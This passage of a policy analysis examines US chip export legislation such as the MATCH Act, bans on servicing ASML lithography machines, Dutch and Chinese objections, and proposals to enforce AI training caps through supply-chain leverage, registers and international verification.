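| **Possible extension** | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days, on easier terms | Not in early reports |
| **Applications to export** | Refused | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial | Not in early reports |
| **Applications to service machines** | Refused | Licence required, no fixed policy | Licence required, no fixed policy | Pressure on allies to stop servicing |
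| **Equipment named** | All DUV immersion machines; tools for cobalt, cryogenic etching and vertical wiring | Control-list entries | Control-list entries | DUV immersion machines; advanced bonding machines |
| **Foreign-owned factories already in China** | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

The committee text also covered fewer factories. The original covered any factory that SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong (another Chinese foundry), the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or any Chinese toolmaker had ever owned or controlled. It also covered factories of their partners in joint ventures or research agreements. Read literally, this could include a factory in Europe whose owner had a research agreement with Huawei. The committee text dropped the partners and no longer named Huawei or Hua Hong, though it would still cover any of their factories that make advanced chips.

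The committee text identifies lithography machines by their control-list entries but omits one condition from the relevant entry, probably the one on overlay, the alignment error between chip layers. If so, the text covers immersion machines regardless of how large that error is, including the NXT:1980i, which Chinese buyers could for a long time order without a Dutch licence.

The committee text also added a clause under which nothing in the Act directs the agencies to impose unilateral controls that lack the same practical effect in allied countries. The clause is probably meant to protect American toolmakers from stricter rules than their foreign competitors face. But an ally could argue that it weakens the agencies' duty to act alone when diplomacy fails, and the Act depends on the threat of that action.

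The June version required the agencies to consult allies when drawing up the list of equipment. It also let the Commerce Department postpone the deadline without the prior agreement of three other departments, and submit its certifications to Congress confidentially. Confidentiality could help an ally that wanted to tighten its controls without provoking Beijing. It would also make it hard for outsiders to check a certification, and the bill exempts the agencies' decisions from most ordinary judicial review.

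According to Busan Ilbo, the December text again gives the Commerce Department 150 days to issue rules and names ASML's immersion machines, hybrid bonding machines and thermocompression bonding machines. Chris McGuire, a National Security Council official under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the text was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in several critical tools that companies are currently allowed to export to China.

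Restricting the bonding machines used to stack chips could do more to limit the number of Chinese AI chips over the next few years than blocking further immersion machines, because memory is probably Huawei's main bottleneck and Huawei also plans to stack its processors. Thermocompression bonding joins the layers of a high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stack with heat and pressure. Hybrid bonding joins copper contacts directly, so that layers can sit closer together and exchange data faster. Restricting these machines would also involve more countries, since Besi in the Netherlands and Hanmi in South Korea are major suppliers.

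The exemption for foreign-owned factories protects Samsung's and SK hynix's existing plants in China. It was in the original bill and isn't part of the later softening. A plant keeps the exemption only while a company from outside the countries of concern owns and operates it, and new factories don't qualify. Samsung could keep running its memory plant in Xi'an, but if it sold the plant to a Chinese company, the plant could no longer import the restricted equipment.

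### The rest of the defence bill

Busan Ilbo also describes two other chip measures in the defence bill. The Chip Security Act is about tracking exported AI chips, and the AI Overwatch Act is about which chips companies may sell to China.

Under the AI Overwatch Act, the Commerce Department would have to refuse all exports of AI chips above a set performance level to companies from China and other countries of concern. It could not change that level for 18 months, so Nvidia could not sell its Blackwell chips to China during that time. An earlier version had a two-year ban.

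For weaker chips that still need a licence, shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the seller supplies to American customers. If Nvidia supplied 400,000 chips of one model in the United States, it could ship at most 200,000 to China. Depending on how Commerce counts, this limit could tighten as a chip gets older, because American customers would move to newer models. Export rules usually loosen as technology gets older.

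Commerce would also have to send Congress each application and draft licence at least 15 days before approving a licence. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, compares the bill to the oversight of arms sales. Congress can stop an arms sale with a joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, and Congress has never blocked a sale this way. If chip licences follow the same procedure, the notice period will mostly bring publicity and delay. The fixed ban on the most powerful chips is a much stronger constraint.

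The defence bill would also direct Commerce to require licences for large-scale remote access to advanced AI chips by companies from China and other countries of concern. The BIS rule of November 2026 is meant to limit such access indirectly, by attaching a condition to the export and transfer of the chips. Another provision of the bill would give Commerce 210 days to decide whether to blacklist organisations that run networks of fake accounts for distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

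The AI Overwatch Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 2 in January, although the White House's AI adviser criticised it. The chip measures gained support after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions about smuggled chips. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that criticism from both parties pushed lawmakers to back a package they had discussed for months. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed on 3 December, the day of the Senate hearing.

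Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to it has a much better chance of passing. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) runs to more than 4,000 pages and includes divisions on water projects and forests, so lawmakers are unlikely to reject it over a provision affecting ASML.

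Passage is still uncertain. Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026) reports that in July the House approved its version of the defence bill by only 216 votes to 212, and that Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version because they opposed the war in Iran. On the morning of 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the MATCH Act might be delayed until 2027. The defence bill, published later that day, included the Act. The House Rules Committee was due to consider the bill on 9 December, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). If the president signed it on 20 December, the 150 days would end on 19 May 2027.

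### Withholding service

A ban on servicing would affect the several hundred immersion machines already in China, which a ban on new machines leaves untouched. Techkoll, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the December text presses allies to stop maintaining tools in Chinese chip factories.

The House versions of the MATCH Act define servicing broadly, to include installation, calibration, repairs, software and firmware updates, training, troubleshooting and maintenance advice, whether provided on site or remotely. A ban on servicing would therefore also bar ASML from helping an owner's own technicians by phone.

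An immersion machine needs this maintenance because it must place patterns to within a few nanometres using parts that wear out. Its laser fires thousands of pulses a second, which gradually damages the laser chamber and the optics that carry the light. The water between the lens and the wafer must stay free of bubbles and particles. The surface that holds the wafer wears down, and the sensors that measure its position drift out of calibration. Engineers replace parts, print test patterns, measure the errors and adjust the machine until the patterns land in the right place.

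CSIS says the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months. A machine that goes without it may keep running at first, but its alignment would probably get worse and then its breakdowns would get longer. Multi-patterning depends on very precise alignment, so the machine might become useless for the critical layers of an AI chip but still be able to print coarser layers or make older chips.

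How fast China would lose machines is the main unknown, and no reliable public figures exist. A simple calculation shows why it matters. On the cautious assumptions used earlier, Huawei's 2026 target takes 11 immersion machines with the older, larger die or 3 with the newer one, out of the 90 that Chinese companies bought in 2024. If a fixed share of the remaining machines failed each year, the time until too few were left would be:

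years = ln(machines needed ÷ 90) ÷ ln(1 − share lost each year)

| Share lost each year | Larger die, 11 machines needed | Smaller die, 3 machines needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.9 years | 9.5 years |
| 50% | 3.0 years | 4.9 years |
| 80% | 1.3 years | 2.1 years |

This calculation assumes that factories would give AI chips priority over everything else and that Huawei's target would not grow. Both assumptions make China look more resilient than it may be. On the other hand, the calculation ignores the immersion machines China bought in other years. Unless the machines fail very quickly, withdrawing service would hurt China's production of phone chips, car chips and memory long before it stopped AI processor production.

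Owners can also slow the losses by taking parts from one machine to repair another, or by buying parts through intermediaries. Local engineers who have worked on ASML's machines can join a Chinese company. Shanghai Aishengna, the new Chinese maker of immersion machines, employs people who understand how they work, and its suppliers may learn to copy some parts. Lenses, the most precise sensors and the vendor's diagnostic software would be much harder to replace.

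Since October 2022, American toolmakers have needed a licence to service equipment in China's advanced factories, yet SMIC has brought a denser process into mass production since then. This suggests that a factory can survive losing some of its service providers. It doesn't show that SMIC could also manage without ASML, because Dutch and Japanese companies could keep working there and lithography machines are harder to maintain than most other tools.

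The wording on servicing strongly affects leverage. The original bill would refuse all service to the listed factories, which would do the most damage but leave little to threaten them with afterwards. The committee text requires a licence without saying how officials must decide, so they could let ASML maintain a machine for six months at a time, on condition that the factory uses it only for older chips. The visiting engineers are best placed to see what the machines are doing and could notice if the factory broke that condition, but a total ban would end their visits.

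### The sponsors' case

Baumgartner says the Act would stop sales of the most advanced chipmaking equipment to China. Supporters argue that American controls achieve little if allied companies can supply what American companies can't. Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025) describes a hearing at which witnesses blamed gaps in allied controls, weak enforcement and too few staff at BIS. The MATCH Act mainly addresses the gaps in allied controls. It would also give BIS more machines, factories and foreign licensing decisions to monitor.

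The Act targets all three gaps that Kevin Wolf, the former export control official, described in 2023. Allies would have to restrict servicing, stop supplying particular Chinese chipmakers and stop supplying Chinese toolmakers. The third restriction could matter most in the long run, because Chinese toolmakers still buy foreign components for machines meant to replace foreign tools.

American toolmakers would benefit from equal treatment. Lam Research of California and Tokyo Electron of Japan both sell etching machines, but since 2022 Lam has faced restrictions that Tokyo Electron has not on supporting advanced Chinese factories. A Chinese factory that loses its American supplier can turn to a Japanese one, so American companies lose sales while China keeps much of its access to tools. The committee text bars the agencies from using the extension in a way that harms the technological leadership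 of American companies compared with allied ones.

A statute would also be harder for a president to trade away than a regulation like the 50 percent rule. Under the MATCH Act, the agencies would have to issue the controls if allies did not, and a president who wanted to stop them would generally need a new law. Allies and companies could therefore plan on the controls lasting up to five years.

A president would still have some discretion. Officials can make exceptions under a presumption of denial, and they would decide whether an ally's controls have the "same practical effect" as American ones. An administration that wanted a trade deal with China could accept weak allied controls as sufficient, particularly if it could certify this in confidence. To the extent that the law did limit the president's discretion, the United States would have less to offer Beijing in return for rare earths.

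In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) defended the Act's premise that American and allied controls are working. Feith said Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. The present gap is consistent with Epoch AI's view that the controls hold Huawei back. But it is weaker evidence that the United States needs stricter controls, because Huawei has fallen this far behind under the existing ones.

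### Objections from The Hague, Brussels and Beijing

In November, the Dutch government told Politico that the Act's reach over ASML was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Its reasons were sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). On 26 November, Foreign Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026).

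The Dutch then lobbied Congress directly. Members of parliament wrote to American lawmakers in early December, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced his own appeal two days later. The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026) reports that Sjoerdsma planned an urgent trip to Washington in the week the defence bill came out.

The sovereignty argument is essentially the one Europeans made in the pipeline dispute of 1982. The Dutch product is harder to replace this time, because the Soviets could find other pipeline equipment but nobody else can supply ASML's most advanced machines. The United States needs those machines for its own chip supply, so it can't punish ASML severely without also hurting Nvidia. But ASML depends more on American parts than the pipeline companies did, and it would be reckless to test how severely Washington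 would punish it.

Sjoerdsma also warned that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. The bill would not go that far, because Samsung's and SK hynix's factories there could still buy and maintain ASML's machines, but the losses could be large. China provided about 16 percent of ASML's revenue in the first half of 2026. Immersion machines made up roughly half of its Chinese sales in 2024. If that is still true, a complete ban on new ones would cost ASML about 8 percent of its revenue, and a ban on servicing would add to the loss.

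Finance Minister Eelco Heinen disputes the security argument itself, saying in The Hague Insider's *Dutch Finance Minister Heinen on MATCH Act* (2026) that ASML's exports will not give China a technological advantage. He is right that China can't overtake TSMC with immersion machines, but SMIC uses them to make Huawei's AI chips, so they have made a difference to what China can produce. A better argument is that China already has more immersion machines than its AI chips need, so a few dozen more would change little while memory is the bottleneck. That argument does not apply to servicing or to bonding machines.

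The Dutch parliament's letter argues that Washington risks undermining the technological lead it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Restricting sales leaves ASML with less money for research and pushes Chinese factories towards Shanghai Aishengna, though that company's planned output for 2026 does not yet make it much of an alternative.

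The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) refers to growing European concern about the American plans, but the Dutch government has been the Act's main critic. The European Commission does not issue ASML's export licences, so its role would be to respond to American pressure. Under a 1996 regulation, it can forbid European companies to comply with foreign laws that it lists, as it has done for some American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. A 2023 anti-coercion law also allows the EU to restrict trade with a country that tries to force a policy on a member state.

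Neither law would solve ASML's problem. If the Commission forbade ASML to follow the MATCH Act, the company could face penalties in Europe for complying and lose American components for refusing. The laws are more useful as a warning to Congress, because European trade restrictions could affect American exporters outside the chip industry.

In July, Beijing denounced the three chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China has an obvious interest in buying the machines, but it could also retaliate by withholding rare earths, or simple chips as in the Nexperia dispute. If the Netherlands adopted the American controls to avoid having them imposed, it would probably be the first target of retaliation. The MATCH Act as introduced offers allies no compensation and only requires the agencies to assess what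 incentives might help.

The damage to cooperation is harder to measure. If Congress treats the Dutch controls of 2023 and 2024 as inadequate and sets a five-month deadline, the next Dutch government may hesitate to agree to anything that Washington could later expand. Supporters can reply that years of diplomacy let Chinese factories buy hundreds of machines. Both sides have a point, but even if the United States had the legal power to impose the controls, it would need Dutch help to enforce them, because it can't inspect ASML's factory or question its engineers on its own.

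## 2021–2026: proposals to use supply-chain control to enforce compute rules

Most American chip controls deny China a product regardless of how China behaves. This can slow a rival but gives it no reason to follow a rule. Several researchers have therefore proposed conditional access, in which suppliers keep delivering as long as the buyer follows a compute rule, such as a cap on the size of training runs. American law already has small schemes of this kind. One lets a listed Chinese factory buy equipment for older chips while its suppliers report on how it uses the machines. Nobody has yet built such a scheme around a limit on AI training.

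### From denial to conditions

Khan set out an early proposal in 2021 as a sequence of options. Governments would first stop China from building advanced chip factories. They could withhold lithography machines, or other chipmaking machines if the Netherlands refused to take part, or both. They could also withhold materials and design software. If that failed, they could restrict the software and licensed circuit designs that Chinese chip designers use. Once China depended on foreign suppliers, governments would set conditions on sales of finished chips and on large purchases of cloud computing. The order matters because a buyer that can get equally good chips at home loses little when a foreign supplier refuses to sell.

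Khan proposed that sellers of AI chips report who buys them in countries of concern, which types they buy and how many. Governments could then cut off buyers that developed or used AI unsafely, or for military purposes, while the rest kept buying. This is an outline of conditional access, although someone would still have to define "unsafe" and investigate what the buyers were doing.

Khan also proposed ways to keep the support of suppliers and allies. Foreign-owned factories in China could keep importing equipment if they obeyed the allied rules on chips. Companies that lost sales would get research funding equal to their lost gross margin (revenue minus the cost of making the goods), leaving them about as well off as before.

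In October 2022 the United States adopted much of the plan for chipmaking machines, but it also barred China from buying the best AI chips. This reduced China's computing power sooner than Khan's sequence would have. It also meant that the United States could no longer threaten to cut off those chips if Chinese buyers broke the conditions.

### Registers, quotas and closed factories

Later proposals aim at everyone who might train a dangerous model, whatever their country. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which appeared in June 2025, would have an international body keep a register of the goods needed to make advanced chips, in three tiers:

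- **Tier 1:** machines and software for designing and making chips, such as EUV machines, inspection tools and EDA software.
- **Tier 2:** components and consumables, such as photomasks, very pure gases and the light-sensitive coating for wafers.
- **Tier 3:** packaging equipment, such as hybrid bonding machines and the tools for making high-bandwidth memory.

Besides the tiers, which classify goods, separate export rules would classify buyers and set how many chips each may have. Companies would declare every transfer of a listed good, and inspectors would compare the declarations with what they found in factories. A mismatch could lead to export controls, sanctions and the loss of future supplies.

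The proposal also includes penalties for other offenders. A chipmaker that exceeded its production quota could lose access to lithography tools, design software and rare earths, though cutting off rare earths would need Beijing's help. The owner of unregistered chips could lose firmware updates, cloud services and even electricity or an internet connection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends this kind of leverage for cases where "direct legal authority is fragmented across borders".

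A penalty has to reach the party that broke the rule, but companies that train models don't buy lithography machines. A threat to withhold the machines would have to be passed from ASML to TSMC, from TSMC to Nvidia, from Nvidia to a cloud provider and from the provider to its tenant. At each step, a company must prefer losing a customer to losing its own supplier, as TSMC did in 2020 when it gave up Huawei as a customer. If each of the four steps worked 90 percent of the time (an invented figure), the threat would reach the tenant only 66 percent of the time. Withholding an input that the offender buys directly therefore makes sense.

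In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated how ready the possible measures were. "High" meant no technical hurdle remained, and "low" meant no working prototype existed.

| Measure | Readiness in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Track chip shipments through makers and distributors | High |
| Watch for the construction of new chip factories | High |
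| Shut down factories in a way that others can verify | High |
| Restrict chipmaking equipment and materials | Medium |
| Inspect working factories, for example to check a quota | Medium |
| Verify that new chips contain the required control features | Low |

The crudest measures were the closest to being ready for use. A rival state can confirm that a factory has closed by using satellites and electricity data, but inspectors at a working factory have to know what it is making. Barnett and colleagues therefore describe a worldwide moratorium on producing new AI chips, which one state might impose alone as a last resort. They cite forecasts that AI computing power would grow a hundredfold by 2030, so much of the hardware for dangerous AI might not exist yet.

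A moratorium would be simple to verify, but nobody could earn an exemption through good behavior. It would also preserve the lead of whoever already owned the most chips, mainly American companies. To impose one alone, the United States would have to stop factories in Taiwan and South Korea, against the wishes of governments whose economies depend on them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from November 2025, would give states a reason to join by letting members bar outsiders from renting AI chips in member countries or using AI models hosted there over the internet. The draft also considers a state that joins, builds its own chip industry and then withdraws. Such a state's factories could keep producing chips for many years, even as its existing chips wear out or become outdated.

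*The Closing Window*, from August 2026, proposes preventing this by controlling who gets chip factories. It recommends letting chipmaking equipment go only to places likely to accept future inspections, and steering small buyers towards renting computing power instead of buying chips. That would keep the supply chain concentrated and leave small buyers with few chips of their own. But officials would have to guess years ahead which governments will cooperate, and China already has many of the machines.

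### How practical the schemes are

Cutting off a cloud customer is possible today, according to Ansari. Governments can already restrict chipmaking equipment and monitor factories, but a full system of production controls would take more engineering. Disabling chips remotely still needs research, and Ansari considers it politically speculative because few states would let a foreign government hold that power.

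*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements. Only two included export controls on chipmaking equipment, and only one restricted outsiders' access to the cloud. Most focused on monitoring chips whose location the authorities already knew.

This emphasis may be a mistake. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking new chips to remain workable even if dangerous models need much less computing power, because the chips would still come from a few factories. Finding hidden chips, however, would get much harder. Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40 percent of full speed, those chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in about a month.

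Supply control also does nothing about chips that buyers already have. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to particular companies. It could trace another 1.1 million only to China in general, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners.

### When a threat deters

A simple test helps to compare these schemes. A buyer that cares only about its own gains and losses will keep a rule if

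gain from a breach < p × v × max(0, S − K)

Here p is the chance that someone detects and punishes the breach, v is the buyer's yearly loss without the input, S is how many years it needs to find a substitute, and K is how many years its stock will last. The loss starts when the stock runs out and ends when the buyer has a substitute, so it lasts S − K years. If the buyer finds a substitute before its stock runs out, it loses nothing.

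Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company would gain $3 billion by breaking a rule and has a 50 percent chance of being punished. It would lose $2 billion a year without the input and would need five years to replace it.

| Stock held | Years without the input | Expected loss | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | $5 billion | Yes |
| 1 year | 4 | $4 billion | Yes |
| 2 years | 3 | $3 billion | No, the company breaks even |
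| 3 years | 2 | $2 billion | No |
| 5 years | 0 | Nothing | No |

A threat to cut off supplies won't deter a buyer with two years of stock, so a buyer that plans to cheat has reason to stock up first. *The Closing Window* warns that states may hoard chips if they expect a ban on advanced AI. Honest buyers who fear an arbitrary cut-off will also stockpile, so a large order is weak evidence that a buyer plans to cheat. Suppliers can respond by delivering only what the buyer needs for the next few months.

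Some inputs are easier to ration than others. A lithography machine works for years, though it needs servicing. Khan compares the light-sensitive coating used in chipmaking to printer ink cartridges, because a factory has to keep buying it. Cloud computing can't be stored, but a tenant may find another provider within weeks.

The test also shows why suppliers can't deter a breach by threatening to withhold an input they already refuse to sell. The yearly loss v counts only what the buyer would lose by breaking the rule instead of keeping it. China gets no EUV machines either way, so for those machines v is zero. Suppliers could regain some leverage by offering to sell them in return for compliance, but that would end the denial they have maintained since 2019.

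The buyer must also believe that compliance will protect it. If there is a chance q that it will lose the input even when it keeps the rule, a breach puts less at risk, and the right-hand side shrinks to

p × (1 − q) × v × max(0, S − K)

If q, the chance of being cut off despite following the rules, is 40 percent, the company with no stockpile expects to lose $3 billion by cheating instead of $5 billion, and the threat no longer deters it. In 2025, the US government gave Chinese buyers a reason to assume q is high by cutting off chip design software for customers who had broken no rule.

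### A training cap and three buyers

Under a hypothetical rule, nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without approval. The figures below are again invented and are meant only to show which of them matter most.

| | Cloud firm | Allied state | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gain from a breach** | $0.3 billion | $20 billion | $200 billion |
| **Chance of detection and punishment (p)** | 50% | 20% | 50% |
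| **Yearly loss from denial (v)** | $1 billion | $30 billion | $10 billion |
| **Years to find a substitute (S)** | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| **Years of stock (K)** | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Expected loss** | $1.5 billion | $24 billion | $15 billion |
| **Does the threat deter?** | Yes | Barely | No |

The cloud firm is the easiest to deter. If it allows a forbidden training run, it gains one customer's business but risks losing its supply of new chips, which no other supplier can yet match in quantity. It would comply if the chance of punishment were above 10 percent. Consistent with this, Malaysia quickly advised its data centres to comply with the American rule of November 2026.

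For the allied state, p is low because its partners might notice the breach and do nothing. The table assumes an 80 percent chance that they notice and a 25 percent chance that they then punish it, so p is 20 percent. If the chance that they punish a breach they have noticed fell to 20 percent, the expected loss would drop to $19.2 billion and the threat would fail. This is plausible because punishing the Netherlands or South Korea would endanger America's own chip supply. Real allies have other reasons to cooperate, including their dependence on American defence, so the test probably understates their reliability.

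China would break the cap even if punishment were certain, because it would then expect to lose only $30 billion. The controls have already ended most of the trade that suppliers could threaten to cut off. If suppliers reopened trade until China had $150 billion a year to lose, the expected loss would rise to $225 billion, which is enough to deter it. But free trade would also let China stockpile, and one more year of stock would reduce the expected loss to $150 billion, which is too little.

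The suppliers could avoid this by renting out computing power or by selling chips that stop working when a licence expires. But the Chinese government would have strong reasons to reject any chip that a foreign government could switch off.

The largest uncertainty is how much a state would gain from a breach. A government that expects AI to decide the military balance may think no loss of trade could outweigh that gain. The gain also depends on what the rival does. If the United States observed the same cap and let China verify it, China would have less reason to fear falling behind, though it might also see a chance to get ahead by cheating. *The Closing Window* expects states to accept lasting limits only if they can verify that their rivals accept them too, and describes a possible agreement built around the United States and China. The numbers also support relying on such an agreement.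 Supply threats could help hold companies and smaller states to it, but would be a poor substitute for an agreement between the two powers.

Punishment also cannot undo a finished training run. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

Finally, a fixed cap would become less effective over time. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years. About 760 H100s, the threshold for the new American rule on remote access, could do that in roughly five months. Many more buyers could then train such a model, and p would fall.

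### The comparison with nuclear suppliers

Advocates of conditional access often cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which 191 states have joined. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and gain access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their facilities, and a state that breaks its promise can lose that access.

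Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would set safety standards, check compliance and help members benefit from AI. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, would withhold advanced AI chips from states that didn't take part. Belfield thinks the agency could start small, as the IAEA did. The IAEA's first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and it now has 178 member countries.

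AI chips resemble nuclear material in some respects. Ansari notes that both have civilian and military uses, require large investments, can be counted, and come through a concentrated supply chain. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that inspectors would need to watch fewer than 20 factories. Critics reply that AI is software and can't be guarded like uranium. Belfield answers that training a leading model takes a great deal of expensive equipment and energy, which inspectors can monitor. This is a good answer for training but a weaker one once a model exists because, according to *The Closing Window*, a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few.

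Chips are harder to control than nuclear material for three reasons. Border guards can detect radiation, but an AI chip looks like other electronics. A power reactor needs fresh fuel, which gives its supplier some leverage over the owner, whereas an AI chip works for years without any deliveries. And a thief can copy a model without removing the original, so an inspector's inventory would show nothing missing.

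The nuclear system also has trouble with states that are willing to accept isolation. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and later built nuclear weapons. A chip agreement would face the same danger, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* rightly identifies the risk that members will build factories before they leave. Each new factory shortens the time a state needs to find a substitute, so generous treatment of members would slowly weaken the threat that keeps them in.

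### Can several layers do better than one?

Chatham House objects to relying on chips alone, because "any single point of control will be circumvented". It cites smuggling through third countries and DeepSeek's success in making good models with limited hardware. It would add controls at other points, which together would be harder to evade:

- Limits on the computing power available for training.
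- Controls on the use of finished models, including who may run which queries and how many.
- Identity checks on anyone who reaches leading AI systems through the cloud.

If each layer stopped 70 percent of attempts (an invented figure) and the failures were unrelated, only 2.7 percent would get through all three. But the failures would often be related, because a group with its own smuggled chips and a downloaded model can avoid both the identity checks and the limits on queries. If the same attempts got past all three layers, 30 percent would succeed, as with a single layer.

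Combining several controls helps more with catching offenders than with punishing them. A company might hide its purchases from a chip registry but not its electricity use or its cloud account, so each additional source of information raises the chance of detection. An additional penalty helps less if the company can quickly replace what it loses. For example, denying it cloud access as well as chips adds little if it can rent from another provider the next month.

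The objection also relies on too high a standard for controls. Smugglers have got around the chip controls, yet Huawei is still far behind Nvidia. A control that can be evaded can still slow a rival or deter a company with a lot to lose. It is much less adequate if a single forbidden model could cause a catastrophe.

Chatham House wants allies to share a system of controls but also to diversify, so that no single actor controls every layer. *The Closing Window* calls for keeping the chip supply chain concentrated. The two aims are compatible only if all the suppliers follow the same rule. If Dutch, Japanese and American companies all refused the same buyer, the number of suppliers wouldn't matter much. If their governments disagreed, the buyer could go to a supplier in the most lenient country. Diversification mainly protects allies against Washington, but it also weakens the threat to cut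 off everyone else.

Ansari proposes building up institutions in layers. Countries would begin with domestic rules for cloud companies, then make bilateral agreements that rely on export controls and chip tracking, and finally adopt a treaty with inspections. The treaty would need tamper-resistant counters in chips, which governments can insist on while chipmaking is concentrated. Ansari estimates that this concentration could erode by about 2032, before the counters are widespread, or last until about 2036. Waiting for the treaty before acting would therefore be risky.

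### Who decides, and who restrains the suppliers

Someone has to decide whether a buyer has broken the rule, and that decision affects every other part of a scheme. Washington could decide alone, which would be fast. Under the MATCH Act, for example, American officials would judge within 150 days whether allies' controls were good enough. But a buyer may doubt that a government in a trade dispute will judge it fairly, which raises q.

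IAEA inspectors report violations, which can go to the United Nations Security Council for a decision on sanctions. The United States and China can both veto the council's decisions, so a similar arrangement for AI could not punish either of them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that an international body set standards and raise alarms while national agencies impose the penalties, but a supplier's government could then ignore an alarm about a major customer.

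Ansari describes a proposal under which a chip's operating licence would need approval from all, or a majority, of a chosen group of governments. Governments could vote on penalties in a similar way. Suppose there are five governments, and each has an 80 percent chance of voting to punish a real breach and a 20 percent chance of voting to punish an innocent buyer.

| Rule for imposing a penalty | Punishes a real breach | Punishes an innocent buyer |
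|---|---|---|
| One government decides | 80% | 20% |
| Majority of five | 94% | 6% |
| All five must agree | 33% | 0.03% |

On these invented numbers, a majority is better than a single government at both protecting the innocent and catching offenders, while unanimity protects the innocent but lets most offenders escape. CoCom's unanimity rule let one member block a sale, but a similar rule for penalties would let one member protect an offender. The calculation assumes the governments judge independently, which is optimistic when several of them depend on the United States for their defence.

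Restraining the suppliers is harder. Most leading AI companies are American, and so are many of the suppliers that would enforce the cap. If the cap stopped a developer in Malaysia but not one in California, other countries would reasonably see it as a way to protect American business. Countries with few chips of their own would have little say. Ansari also warns that established AI companies could influence the rules to keep out competitors and academic researchers, and that authoritarian governments could abuse central control over computing power.

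Published rules, a right of appeal and automatic restoration of supply would make arbitrary penalties less likely, but they wouldn't force the United States to obey its own cap. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could threaten it with enormous losses to deter it from breaking the cap, since American AI companies would need years to replace ASML's machines, TSMC's factories or Korean memory. But almost certainly none of these governments would carry out the threat, because the United States could retaliate against their companies and withdraw its military protection.

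China is the only country that has recently changed American policy by cutting off supplies. In 2025 it used rare earths to get the 50 percent rule suspended, acting in its own interests and for reasons unrelated to AI safety. A treaty could instead oblige all supplier countries to suspend deliveries to any member that exceeded the cap, including the United States. Governments might be somewhat less afraid to act if they shared the obligation, but Congress would first have to accept a treaty that let foreign governments cut off American companies.
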